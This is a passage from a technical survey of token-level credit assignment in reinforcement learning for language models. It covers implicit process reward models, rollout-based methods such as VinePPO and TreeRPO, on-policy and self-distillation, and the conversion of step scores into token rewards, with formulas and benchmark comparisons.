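Updating the reward model during training was essential. When Cui and colleagues trained a version in advance on 500,000 extra examples and then froze it, it became less accurate as the policy changed. Even when they kept updating that version, it did worse than the plain copy of the starting model. They suspect a reward model copied from the policy suits the policy's own answers better.

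PRIME also reaches about the same accuracy as VinePPO, which relies on rollouts, in less than a tenth of the time. On a 1.1-billion-parameter model, 96 steps of PRIME took 1.2 hours and gave 18.8% on MATH, while VinePPO took 13.9 hours and gave 18.4%.

These results support the use of an implicit PRM, but they don't show that the gain comes from finer credit. Cui and colleagues tried the running sum in two roles. As a baseline, it gives token t the advantage

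outcome − qₜ₋₁

As a source of rewards, which is PRIME's approach, it gives

outcome + (r(y) − qₜ₋₁)

because the implicit rewards from token t to the end add up to r(y) − qₜ₋₁. Average accuracy was 36.6% with the baseline and 37.8% with the rewards, compared with 36.0% for REINFORCE with neither. Cui and colleagues conclude that implicit PRMs work better as reward models than as value models. But the two formulas differ only by r(y), which is the same for every token of an answer. The additional 1.2 points therefore came from a second verdict on the whole answer, perhaps because r(y) distinguishes near misses from hopeless attempts where the program gives both a 0.

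Cui and colleagues also point to a theorem about reward shaping. Adding rewards that each equal the change in some potential can speed up learning without changing which policy is best. The implicit rewards have this form, with qₜ as the potential. But the theorem requires the potential to end at the same value for every answer, whereas qₜ ends at r(y). A large enough error in the reward model's score could therefore change which answers training favours.

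### SPRO

PRIME still needs a second model in training. Wu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning*, remove it and let the policy serve as its own reward model. In their method, SPRO, a token's reward is the scaled log ratio of its probability under the current policy to its probability under the starting model. The advantage of token t in answer i is

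GRPO advantage of answer i + (qᵢₜ − average qₜ of the answers with at least t tokens)

The second part compares the running sums of different answers at the same token position. It leaves out answers that have already ended, so long answers don't gain an advantage just from their length.

Wu and colleagues trained the same starting model as Cui and colleagues, on the same problems. The best average scores on six tests were 34.2% for GRPO, 36.0% for PRIME and 38.6% for SPRO. The 12.9% improvement over GRPO reported for SPRO is relative, and the absolute difference is 4.4 percentage points. SPRO's answers were also about a third shorter than GRPO's, which made its training steps faster, at 228 seconds compared with 272. PRIME took 1,068 seconds per step. This overhead is far larger than Cui and colleagues measured, so it seems to depend heavily on the implementation. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct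 the differences were small, with scores of 21.0% for GRPO, 20.9% for PRIME and 22.4% for SPRO.

The justification for SPRO is weaker than these results. Wu and colleagues rely on a proof that any language model is optimal for some reward function, but that function may not be the right one. They also argue that a policy close to the optimum must give better rewards than a separately trained model. Yuan, Li and colleagues found evidence against this when they used their implicit PRMs to solve MATH problems directly. The DPO version was the best at choosing solutions, but its score on the problems fell from 45.2% before training to 25.8%. The KTO version was the worst at choosing solutions and the only one that got better at solving problems, scoring 46.6%.

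SPRO's token rewards also contain no new evidence about the answer. A token's reward is positive if earlier updates have made it more likely. If those updates happened to favour multiplying in the train problem, multiplying would get a positive reward, and only the GRPO part of the advantage would discourage it. Such feedback may be unstable. When Wu and colleagues used the single-token log ratios with PRIME's way of grouping rewards, accuracy fell from 35.6% at step 120 to 11.4% at step 160. Using running sums delayed the collapse until after step 400, and comparing these sums position by position prevented it for the 596 steps of the experiment.

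### One total, many divisions

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, object to the way implicit PRMs learn. The loss depends only on the total reward of an answer, so many ways of dividing that total among the tokens fit the labels equally well. Suppose a reward model gives the wrong train solution a total of −0.5. Here are two possible divisions:

| Division | Step 1 (convert) | Step 2 (multiply) | Step 3 (answer) | Total | Loss |
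|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.25 | −0.625 | −0.125 | −0.5 | 0.47 |
| B | −0.5 | +0.125 | −0.125 | −0.5 | 0.47 |

Division A matches the true advantages. Division B penalizes the correct conversion and rewards the mistake, but both divisions give the same loss on this answer. A reward model could learn something like division B if failed answers in its training data often happened to open with a certain phrase.

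The identity for running sums limits this freedom, at least in principle. Under division B, the sum after step 1 is −0.5, which implies that most answers continuing from this conversion get low rewards, including the many that go on to divide correctly. If training fixed the right total for every possible answer, it would rule out division B and determine every token's reward. In practice, training uses a handful of answers per problem, and few of them share more than their first words. This may be why Yuan, Li and colleagues gained more from adding answers than from adding problems.

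The ambiguity matters less for ranking finished answers than for finding errors, and Gao and colleagues' tests fit that pattern. They trained reward models on the answers of four fine-tuned models, using one right and one wrong answer per problem. With Qwen3-8B as the base, an implicit PRM matched or beat all but one of its rivals at best-of-N selection. With the smaller Qwen3-0.6B, it scored only 25.4 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. Unfamiliar formatting may explain part of that low score, because the training answers used tags such as ASSESS and VERIFY, while ProcessBench's solutions don't.

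### Training a score for every prefix

Gao and colleagues' remedy is to train the score of every prefix instead of only the total. Their implicit prefix-value reward model (IPVRM) divides the running sum by the number of tokens so far, which gives the prefix score sₜ = qₜ / t. The loss then applies the final verdict to every prefix of the answer:

if the answer is right: −log σ(sₜ − m), averaged over all t

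if the answer is wrong: −log [1 − σ(sₜ + m)], averaged over all t

The margin m, which they set to 5, pushes the scores of successful and failed answers further apart.

In the wrong train solution, all 36 prefixes get the label "wrong", including the one that ends after the correct conversion. That label means only that one continuation from the prefix failed. Across many answers, three in four that begin with the conversion succeed, so prefixes that end there get the label "right" three times as often as "wrong". The model would learn a fairly high score for the conversion, and division B would no longer fit the data. Each label is in effect the result of a single rollout, so the model has to average out the noise by generalizing across similar prefixes.

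FreePRM, by Zheng and colleagues, also uses the final answer to give earlier steps provisional labels. IPVRM instead applies the idea to log ratios, so one pass through the model still scores every token.

The table gives ProcessBench scores for the implicit PRM, for IPVRM, and for Q-RM, a token-level reward model that learns from pairs and doesn't use log ratios.

| Base model | Implicit PRM | Q-RM | IPVRM |
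|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 37.7 | 38.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.3 | 45.6 |

Training on prefixes helped every model, but the gain shrank from 13.7 points for the smallest to 3.4 for the largest. A larger model may generalize well enough to learn sensible divisions without this training. The best score is still well below that of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model trained on PRM800K's human labels, although the base models differ.

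The size of the gain also depends on how the test combines token rewards into step scores. In the figures above, each step's score is the sum of its own token rewards. When Gao and colleagues instead used the running sum from the start of the answer, which is closer to what IPVRM learns, Qwen3-0.6B scored 32.1 with IPVRM and 23.8 with the implicit PRM.

### Training on tokens the policy didn't write

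An implicit reward model can also score tokens that the policy might have written but didn't. Gao and colleagues use this in distribution-level reinforcement learning (DistRL). At the point where the train solution uses "multiply", the policy may have given "divide" a probability of 0.6. Ordinary training could only make "multiply" less likely. DistRL can also raise the probability of "divide" directly, without sampling an answer that contains it.

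DistRL considers only tokens with a probability of at least 0.1 and gives each an advantage equal to the log ratio of its probabilities under the reward model and the current policy. This extra update has a small weight (0.1) and often covers few tokens, since an average position has only 1.33 above the threshold. For the tokens that the policy wrote, DistRL combines the GRPO advantage with the implicit rewards of the following tokens.

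Gao and colleagues trained policies with each method and measured average accuracy on five mathematics tests.

| Base model | GRPO, outcome only | PRIME | SPRO | GRPO with IPVRM | DistRL with IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 14.5% | 15.2% | 15.3% | 16.3% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4.2% | 3.9% | 4.4% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.8% | 9.2% | 8.6% | 9.9% | 10.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.5% | 34.4% | 35.3% | 36.3% | 37.7% |

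DistRL with IPVRM had the best average in every row. Its lead over outcome rewards was clear for the two Qwen models and about half a point for the Llama models. PRIME and SPRO gained much less here than in their own papers, and both did worse than outcome rewards alone on Llama-3.2-3B. Poor token rewards can lower accuracy, as they did on Qwen3-0.6B, where adding an ordinary implicit PRM to GRPO reduced it from 14.5% to 13.3%.

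The prefix scores account for only part of IPVRM's lead over the implicit PRM. With DistRL on Qwen3-0.6B, replacing the implicit PRM with IPVRM raised accuracy from 14.7% to 15.4%. Accuracy rose further to 16.7% when the reward model's updates during training gave more weight to surprising outcomes, such as a wrong answer to a problem the policy usually solves. Without this weighting, IPVRM's accuracy on Llama-3.2-1B soon fell almost to chance, and the policy ended up worse than with a frozen reward model.

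### What prefix training still assumes

IPVRM assumes that the correctness of a final answer is a good enough label for the text before it. If a model makes a mistake and later corrects it, every prefix gets the label "right", including those that end just after the mistake. Gao and colleagues accept this noise to get a label at every token. The method also needs final answers that a program can check. The reward model needs continual updates because the chance of success from a prefix changes with the policy.

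A less obvious assumption concerns the step from prefix scores to token rewards. IPVRM trains the average sₜ, but the reward for a token is the change in the running sum qₜ. In terms of the scores, this is

qₜ − qₜ₋₁ = sₜ + (t − 1)(sₜ − sₜ₋₁)

The reward therefore depends on the level of the prefix score as well as its change. If the score stays at −5 through the second half of a failed answer, every token in that half gets −5, even though none of them made success less likely. Gao and colleagues rescale the rewards across several answers to the same problem, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. They describe the token signal as a local guide for training, not as a change in the probability of success.

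They also tested that signal directly. At random points in answers to MATH problems, they took the five most likely next tokens, completed an answer from each, and compared the token's reward with the result. Over 2,500 completions, the correlation was 0.02, which chance alone would often produce. Even perfect token advantages would correlate weakly with single outcomes, since one token rarely decides whether an answer succeeds, so the test can't show that the rewards are wrong. The score of the whole prefix did predict success to some extent. Given one successful and one failed completion, it ranked the successful one higher about 64% of the time. The evidence that IPVRM is accurate therefore applies to prefixes and steps, while the evidence that it is useful for single tokens comes from the improvement in the trained policies.

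## The case for computing dense feedback during training

Labels stored before training can go out of date because the policy keeps changing, which is also why PRIME's frozen reward model became less accurate.

In the train problem, dividing had an advantage of +0.25 when the policy chose it five times in seven. If the policy later divides 95% of the time, the value after the conversion rises to 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.125 = 0.956, and the advantage of dividing falls to +0.04. A stored label of +0.25 would then give dividing nearly six times as much credit as it should get. Correctness labels stay accurate longer, since multiplying is wrong whatever the policy does, but stored solutions contain the mistakes of an earlier model.

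The alternative is to grade answers from the current policy. Some researchers do this by continuing each answer many times from intermediate points. Others have a teacher model score every token.

### Fresh continuations in VinePPO

VinePPO replaces PPO's value network with fresh rollouts from the current policy, normally nine from the start of each step. The train solution would need 27 extra rollouts, nine from the start and nine from each of the two boundaries between steps. These rollouts are used only to estimate values, and the policy doesn't train on them.

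Kazemnejad and colleagues kept everything else in PPO the same, including settings they had tuned for PPO, so the comparison isolates the effect of better credit assignment. VinePPO was more accurate than PPO and GRPO on MATH and GSM8K, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters. Its updates took up to five times as long as PPO's for the smaller model and twice as long for the larger one, but it needed fewer of them to match PPO's best accuracy. The smaller model needed 9 times fewer updates and about a third of the time, and the larger model needed 2.8 times fewer updates and about two-thirds of the time. On the smaller model, raising the number of continuations from one to three to nine improved accuracy and shortened training overall.

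Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO's and PPO's value estimates with reference values from 256 rollouts. VinePPO's estimates were within 0.05 of the reference 70–90% of the time, while the accuracy of PPO's network started low and reached 65%. An estimate from nine rollouts can't be that close to a true value of 0.5, since the nearest possible results are 4/9 and 5/9. VinePPO's high accuracy therefore suggests that most prefixes were already almost certain to succeed or fail. The researchers also found that most steps had little or no advantage, so VinePPO uses many of its rollouts to measure changes close to zero.

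GRPO might have matched VinePPO with the same amount of sampling. Every method trained on 64 answers per problem, but VinePPO also sampled extra continuations.

### A tree sampled for every problem

*TreeRPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) takes its values from a tree that the current policy generates for each problem. Unlike a stored preference tree, this tree records how much the branches differ. Each piece of text gets the average result of the pieces that directly follow it, as in the tree version of Segment Policy Optimization.

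Here is a small tree for the train problem, with two branches at each point and three levels. The results are invented.

| Piece of text | Follows | Results of its endings | Average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Convert to 0.75 hours | Problem | 1, 1, 0, 1 | 0.75 | +1 |
| B. Convert to 0.45 hours | Problem | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | −1 |
| A1. Divide 60 by 0.75 | A | 1, 1 | 1 | +1.33 |
| A2. Multiply 60 by 0.75 | A | 0, 1 | 0.5 | −1.33 |
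| B1. Divide 60 by 0.45 | B | 0, 0 | 0 | −1.33 |
| B2. Question the conversion | B | 1, 0 | 0.5 | +1.33 |

Each piece's advantage depends only on how it compares with its siblings. A2 and B2 both succeed half the time, but their advantages have opposite signs because A2 made a good position worse and B2 improved a bad one. The endings after A1 and after B1 drop out of training because both endings in each pair have the same result.

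The advantage is (R − μ) / [μ(1 − μ)], where R is the average for the piece and μ is the average for its group of siblings. Yang, Guo and colleagues don't divide by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, because that would give averages of 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51 the same advantages as results of 0, 0, 1 and 1. For right-or-wrong results, their formula divides by the variance instead of the standard deviation, so results of 0, 0, 1 and 1 get advantages of ±2, where GRPO would give ±1. This contradicts their claim that the formula preserves GRPO's scale for such results.

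In the TreeRPO experiments, each point had eight branches, and each piece could contain up to 384 tokens. A full tree has 8 + 64 + 512 = 584 pieces, or up to about 224,000 tokens. GRPO samples eight answers of up to 1,152 tokens each, or about 9,200 in total, so TreeRPO could require about 24 times as much sampling. The real ratio is lower because many answers end early. If every answer ended in its second piece, the ratio would be 4.5.

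After 360 updates, TreeRPO had raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on four mathematics tests from 19.0% to 35.5%. This was 2.9 percentage points higher than with GRPO, and the answers were 18.1% shorter. Both methods used the same number of problems per update, so GRPO again had much less text to learn from. Yang, Guo and colleagues tested only this model, and acknowledge that sampling the trees is slow and that cutting text at a fixed length is crude.

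### Testing only the decisive segment

If most steps change nothing, a method could save rollouts by first guessing which ones matter. Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, do this for agents that act over many turns. Their method is called PROVER:

1. The policy makes eight attempts at a task. If some succeed but fewer than half do, a judge model compares one success with the failures and proposes a segment of up to four turns that may explain the difference.
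2. PROVER restores the situation just before the segment and just after it, and the current policy makes eight fresh attempts from each.
3. If the success rate is higher after the segment, the method adds the difference to the GRPO advantage of the segment's tokens. Otherwise it changes nothing.

Suppose two of the original eight attempts succeed. The version of GRPO that only subtracts the mean gives every token in a successful attempt 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If two of eight fresh attempts succeed when started just before the segment, and six of eight succeed when started just after it, the segment's tokens get an additional 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, for a total of 1.25. The additional 0.5 is calculated entirely from the rollouts, since the judge only chooses the segment.

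PROVER ignores negative differences, so noise can raise a useless segment's score but never lower it. If the true success rate is 50% both before and after the segment, eight attempts from each point would show an improvement 40% of the time.

Jung and colleagues also gave GRPO as many extra rollouts as PROVER used, which addresses the question that VinePPO and TreeRPO left open. The table shows average scores on ALFWorld, WebShop and question answering with a search tool. CriticSearch uses the same judge model as PROVER but turns the judge's verdicts directly into credit.

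| Method | 2B parameters | 4B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1 | 60.1 |
| GRPO with extra rollouts | 53.6 | 59.8 |
| Segment Policy Optimization, chain version | 50.5 | 60.6 |
| CriticSearch | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| PROVER | 59.4 | 64.4 |

Extra attempts alone didn't help GRPO, and rollouts at fixed boundaries helped little or made results worse. The choice of segment seems crucial. When Jung and colleagues replaced the judge with random selection, the larger policy averaged 59.7, slightly below ordinary GRPO. The judge didn't need to be especially strong, since using GPT-5.4-mini as the judge led to better policies than using the larger GPT-5.4. For the larger policy, PROVER generated only 2.4% to 16.8% more tokens than GRPO, depending on the task, although a training step took 62% longer on the search task.

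### A teacher that scores every token

Rollouts are too expensive for single tokens, but a teacher model can score all the tokens of an answer in one pass. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own answer and the teacher computes the probability it would have given each token at that point. The reward is

rₜ = log π_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π_student(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

If the student assigns "multiply" a probability of 0.3 in the train solution and the teacher assigns it 0.03, the reward is log 0.03 − log 0.3 = −2.30. A token gets a positive reward when the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does. The method needs no reference answers or step boundaries, and it can score unfinished answers.

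*On-Policy Distillation*, an article by the AI company Thinking Machines, contrasts scoring the student's own answers with ordinary distillation, in which the student imitates text that the teacher wrote. Imitation teaches the student what to do in situations the teacher gets into. If the student makes an early mistake that the teacher would never make, it reaches a situation it wasn't trained on and may make more mistakes. Scoring the student's own answers teaches it how to continue after its mistakes.

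In the article, the student treats a question about how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and gets it wrong. The teacher gives the heaviest penalties to the tokens that begin the misleading phrases. The wrong final answer gets no penalty because it follows predictably from the text before it. In the train solution, "45" would likewise get a reward near zero once the student had multiplied.

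The Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba found that on-policy distillation took much less compute than reinforcement learning. Starting from a model that scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, reinforcement learning reached 67.6% with 17,920 hours of processor time, while on-policy distillation reached 74.4% with 1,800 hours. Thinking Machines obtained a similar result, raising an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates. These comparisons leave out the compute used to train the teacher, and a developer working on the most capable model may have no better model to use as a teacher.

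### The model as its own teacher

Self-distillation removes the need for a stronger model by giving the teacher more information instead. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their version self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO). The policy attempts a problem and receives feedback f, such as an error message, a failed test or a successful attempt from the same group. The same model then reads its original attempt again with the feedback in its prompt. The advantage of token v at position t is

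log π(v | x, f, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) − log π(v | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Like DistRL, SDPO can train on tokens that the policy didn't write. In a real example, a model wrote a Python function that returned the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback was to leave out n. When the model was given that feedback, its predictions differed from its earlier code at only a few tokens.

On LiveCodeBench v6, a set of programming problems, SDPO raised an 8-billion-parameter model to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It matched GRPO's final score using a quarter as many generated answers. Error messages also provide a signal when every attempt fails and GRPO's advantages are all zero.

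Hübotter and colleagues also tested SDPO where the only feedback was whether an answer was right, using successful attempts to explain the failed ones. These are the best scores within five hours of training:

| Task | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | Qwen3-8B, SDPO | Olmo3-7B, GRPO | Olmo3-7B, SDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 74.5 | 80.9 | 56.7 | 80.0 |
| Physics | 72.7 | 75.6 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| Biology | 59.9 | 56.8 | 55.8 | 52.8 |
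| Materials science | 77.1 | 78.4 | 75.0 | 79.1 |
| Tool use | 67.7 | 68.5 | 65.0 | 62.1 |

SDPO won seven of the ten comparisons, but much of its average lead comes from Olmo3's 23-point gain in chemistry. Its lead averages one point across the other nine comparisons. The case for SDPO is therefore stronger where the feedback explains what went wrong.

### A preference is not a measure of correctness

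A teacher's reward shows how much more or less the teacher likes a token than the student does. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) describes what the reward should measure instead. Imagine a teacher that is the policy itself, restricted to the answers in which it succeeds. By Bayes' rule, this teacher's log ratio for a token is

log (value after the token) − log (value before it)

so it favours a token exactly when the token raises the policy's chance of success. If one token carried the whole choice to multiply, its reward would be log(0.125 / 0.75) = −1.79. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* finds that real teachers fall short of this ideal when they see only a brief final answer. Knowing that the answer is 80 doesn't by itself reveal which step went wrong.

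In *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation*, Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues at Apple (2026) measured how closely a teacher's update matches the update that would most improve the student's success. They took two small Qwen3 models as students and gave each eight possible teachers. Three were larger models, and five were the student itself with worked solutions in its prompt. For each question, they sampled 45,000 to 200,000 continuations to estimate how often the student succeeded after each likely next token. They scored the match between the two updates from −1 (opposite) to +1 (identical).

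The average score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, was only about +0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.83 to 0.91. When only two tokens are compared, the score is effectively −1 or +1, so an average of 0.03 would mean the teacher favours the better token about 51.5% of the time. Measurement error probably explains part of this low average, since each success rate could be based on as few as 20 continuations. Many disagreements are also about style, such as "four" or "4", and do not affect the answer.

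The teachers were more useful on wrong answers than on right ones. The average was between 0.03 and 0.06 on wrong answers and about 0.01 or less on right ones. The average on wrong answers rose to about 0.1 when the researchers gave more weight to the choices that most affected success. No teacher was best in every case. For the smaller student, seeing a correct solution gave a better signal than a larger model did, while an 8-billion-parameter teacher was best for the larger student on BoolQ.

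Armandpour and colleagues also show that a version of GRPO without length normalization gives the ideal update on average. More samples therefore reduce the noise in outcome rewards, but they don't correct a teacher's misplaced preference. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* adds that a higher-scoring teacher isn't always useful. In its experiments, distillation worked only when the teacher's reasoning was compatible with the student's and the teacher could do something the student hadn't already learned.

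### Effects that appear later

Another objection, raised by Li and colleagues, is that the teacher's log ratio at one token doesn't account for the evidence built up earlier or the final outcome. If an early choice leads the student into a passage where it does badly, the later tokens receive the penalties and the early choice may receive none.

Agrawal, Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger*, trace this to a term that SDPO omits from the gradient of the distillation loss. SDPO includes the term for the disagreement at the current token but not the one that credits each token with the disagreements that follow it. In a two-step example with a student that can represent only some policies, training on the first term alone leads to an expected reward of 1/3, while the full gradient leads to 2/5. The example proves that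 the problem can occur but doesn't show that it is common. Thinking Machines considered including later rewards and found no benefit in practice.

Agrawal and colleagues prove that moving towards a better teacher can even lower the reward for a while. Suppose there are three possible answers:

| Answer | Reward | Student's probability | Teacher's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.05 | 0.60 |
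| Mediocre | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| Bad | 0 | 0.15 | 0.39 |

In an invented example that follows the structure of the researchers' own, the teacher's expected reward is 0.605 and the student's is 0.45. A small idealized update on the usual distillation loss takes probability away from the mediocre answer, which is worth 0.5. About 31% of that probability goes to the excellent answer and 69% to the bad one, a mixture worth 0.31, so the student's expected reward falls. Matching the teacher exactly would raise the student's expected reward, but training usually stops short of that.

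DistIL trains the student to minimise −Σ π_teacher(v) · log π_student(v), summed over the possible next tokens v at each point the student reaches. It also uses later disagreements between teacher and student to adjust the student's earlier choices. Under standard assumptions, a small DistIL update towards a better teacher can't lower the expected reward. On science questions, DistIL generally outperformed SDPO and was more stable. In biology, the share of questions that SDPO could solve within 16 attempts fell markedly after about 100 updates.

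### Conflicts between teacher and outcome

Researchers often add a teacher model's feedback to an outcome reward, because the feedback doesn't depend on whether the answer is correct and the reward doesn't show where the mistakes are. Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *When Sparse Reward Meets Dense Distillation*, found that at about 40% of token positions, one signal raises the token's probability while the other lowers it. When an answer is correct, for example, the outcome reward makes every token in it more likely, but the teacher may assign a higher probability to a different token. The measurement doesn't show which signal is right at those positions.

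The two signals can also differ greatly in strength. If g is the size of the reward gradient divided by that of the distillation gradient, and α is the weight on distillation, an update makes the student match the teacher less well whenever

cosine of the angle between the gradients < −α / [(1 − α)g]

With equal weights and g = 1,000, a cosine just below −0.001 is enough. The ratio reached 13,000 in some experiments. In one GSM8K test, runs that simply added the signals improved at first, then collapsed by step 500. Jiang and colleagues suggest that repeated conflicts make the answers more alike, until whole groups get the same reward and there are no reward differences for GRPO to use. They kept training stable by rescaling the two signals and removing or reducing the teacher's signal where it conflicted with the reward.

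### One or two tokens per answer

If a teacher's scores are so mixed, most of them may be unnecessary. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability*. The teacher scored every token, but the student trained on only one or two tokens in each answer. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics competitions for two of their nine teacher–student pairs.

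| Tokens used for training | 1.7B student, 30B teacher | 4B student, 4B teacher |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 8.7% | 6.1% |
| All | 27.5% | 16.1% |
| One at random | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| The one with the lowest reward | 26.8% | 14.3% |
| The one with the highest reward | 29.0% | 16.4% |
| Both of these | 28.9% | 15.4% |

Supervising even one random token per answer led to a clear improvement, but it fell well short of supervising them all. One well-chosen token did about as well as thousands. Across the nine pairs, the best sparse version beat full supervision in seven and matched it in two. That count overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers tried several versions and took the best for each pair, and leads of a point or two could be due to chance. The finding that one or two tokens can be enough doesn't depend on those small leads, and it also held in tests on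 programming problems and with Llama models.

The students' accuracy did not depend only on how closely they matched their teachers. When the 1.7-billion-parameter student trained only on the highest-reward tokens, its accuracy more than tripled, even though its divergence from the teacher rose from 0.37 to 0.75. Full supervision reduced the divergence to 0.19 but gave slightly lower accuracy. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that many later tokens follow from an early mistake, so correcting them prepares the student for situations it won't meet again.

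Training on one token per answer saves little time or computation. Selecting the extreme tokens still requires a score for every token, and the student model still has to generate just as many answers, which takes most of the time and computation.

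## Whether step scores can be turned into token rewards

A teacher model can score every token of an answer, but datasets such as PRM800K and Math-Shepherd contain scores for steps. If step scores could be converted into accurate token rewards, developers could reuse those labels and the process reward models trained on them. They would not need a suitable teacher or thousands of rollouts per answer.

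### What token-level training requires

Token-level training needs a signal at every token. Scores at different points in one answer also have to be comparable, or a higher score won't mean a better token. The feedback must cover the answers the current policy generates, including mistakes earlier models never made. Since the policy keeps changing, new feedback has to be easy to produce.

| Feedback | Signal at every token | Comparable along one answer | Covers the current policy's answers | Cheap to renew |
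|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome labels | Only by repeating one score | Yes, but all tokens score the same | Yes | Yes, if a program can check the answer |
| Step labels | No, only at step ends | Success rates are; correctness marks are clear only up to the first error | Stored labels don't, but a PRM can score new answers | Not with human graders or rollouts; a PRM's scores are cheap |
| Stage scores | No, one per stage | Only if all stages share a scale | Yes, if a judge grades during training | Needs judge calls or rollouts for each answer |
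| Preference trees | No, only at forks | Only within a fork | Only if the current policy writes the branches | No, each fork needs new branches and labels |

Correctness marks become ambiguous after the first error, as in step 3 of the train solution, so *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses only the position of that error as its label. Stage scores can also be ambiguous. FaithMed grades a search and a final answer on different medical criteria, so a higher score for the search doesn't mean the search contributed more.

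No row meets all four requirements. Step labels come closest when used to train a PRM, which can then score the current policy's answers with little compute. But the PRM doesn't provide a reliable signal within each step.

### PRM scores in the middle of a step

PRMs normally learn to give scores only at the ends of steps. This is a problem for the obvious conversion, which reads the PRM's score after every token and treats each change as that token's reward. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes the usual setup, in which a special marker follows each step and the PRM's output at the marker is its score for the text so far. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the training loss ignores the outputs at all other tokens. Training therefore never corrects what the PRM would output partway through a step, such as after "60 multiplied by". If the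 labels are correctness marks, the right output there is also unclear, because an unfinished step may be neither right nor wrong.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, measured a similar problem in reward models that score whole answers and are trained only on the score at the last token. Given two complete responses, these models picked the better one 84–94% of the time. Given only the first half of each, they did so 48–60% of the time, which is close to chance. Some of the drop is unavoidable, since a response can go wrong in its second half. But adding two loss terms raised accuracy on half-responses from 52.0% to 74.3% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 60.1% to 88.9% for a 32-billion-parameter one, without reducing accuracy on complete responses. One term pulls every intermediate score towards the final score, and the other pulls neighbouring scores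 together. The low accuracy on half-responses was therefore mostly due to the training method. PRMs learn from several points in each answer, so their scores partway through a step are probably less erratic.

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that mid-step scores can be useful. The researchers used PRMs to discard weak candidates in a beam search before each step was complete. For two PRMs, scores at the halfway point explained 63% and 72% of the variation in scores at the end of the step. After 64 tokens, the correlation with the final score was above 0.9. Discarding candidates early cut the search's computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9, with about the same accuracy.

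Part of that correlation may come from earlier steps, because a candidate that starts badly will score low both halfway through a step and at its end. Discarding candidates also requires less precision than rewarding tokens. If two candidates score 0.3 and 0.7, an error of 0.05 doesn't change their order. But if one token changes the score by 0.01, the same error is five times as large as that token's reward.

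### Rewards at the end of a step

A developer can instead place the PRM's score on the last token of each step and let the training method pass it back to earlier tokens. With no discount for later rewards and no learned value estimate, the multiplier for token t is the sum of all rewards from that token on:

Gₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

Only the last token of a step has a reward, so the sum of rewards from a token onward is the same for every token in the step. Suppose a judge gives the three steps of the train solution scores of +1, −1 and 0. The 12 tokens of step 1 each get 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, the 15 tokens of step 2 each get −1, and the 9 tokens of step 3 each get 0. The sums differ between steps but don't show which token in step 2 was wrong.

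Discounting later rewards would give the tokens in a step different scores based only on their position. With a discount factor of 0.95 per token, the last token of step 2 would get −1 and the first −0.49, regardless of where the mistake was. A learned value network could distinguish between the tokens, but only if its estimates were accurate at every token. Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO's value networks ranked even whole steps poorly.

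Many methods give every token in a step equal credit. Liu, Yu and colleagues use their PRM only to find the first wrong step, then give every token before it the same partial reward. Suppose that this reward is 0.5 and that four of eight answers are right, while the other four go wrong after a third of their tokens, as the train solution does. A right answer has an average reward of 1 and a wrong one 0.5 × 12/36 = 0.17, so the group average is 0.58. Subtracting this average gives the conversion an advantage of −0.08 and the rest of the wrong answer −0.58. For more capable models, the researchers raise any negative advantage before the first error to zero, which would remove the penalty on the conversion.

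If every token in a step gets equal credit, there is still a choice about whether to adjust for the step's length. If each of the 15 tokens in step 2 gets the full step score of −0.625, the total is −9.4, and a longer step with the same score would get a larger penalty. *PAMT* (2026), a method for training translation models, divides the step's score by its number of tokens, so each token would get −0.04 and the total would stay at −0.625. When training then adds later rewards to each token's own, the first token gets the full −0.625 from this step and the last gets only −0.04, a difference that again depends only on position.

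### Tracing a step score back to its tokens

To give tokens within a step different credit for a better reason than position, a method has to find out which of them affected the score. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, do this with an existing PRM and no further training of it. Their method, Process-to-Token (P2T), works as follows:

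1. The PRM scores a step at its end. Call this score R.
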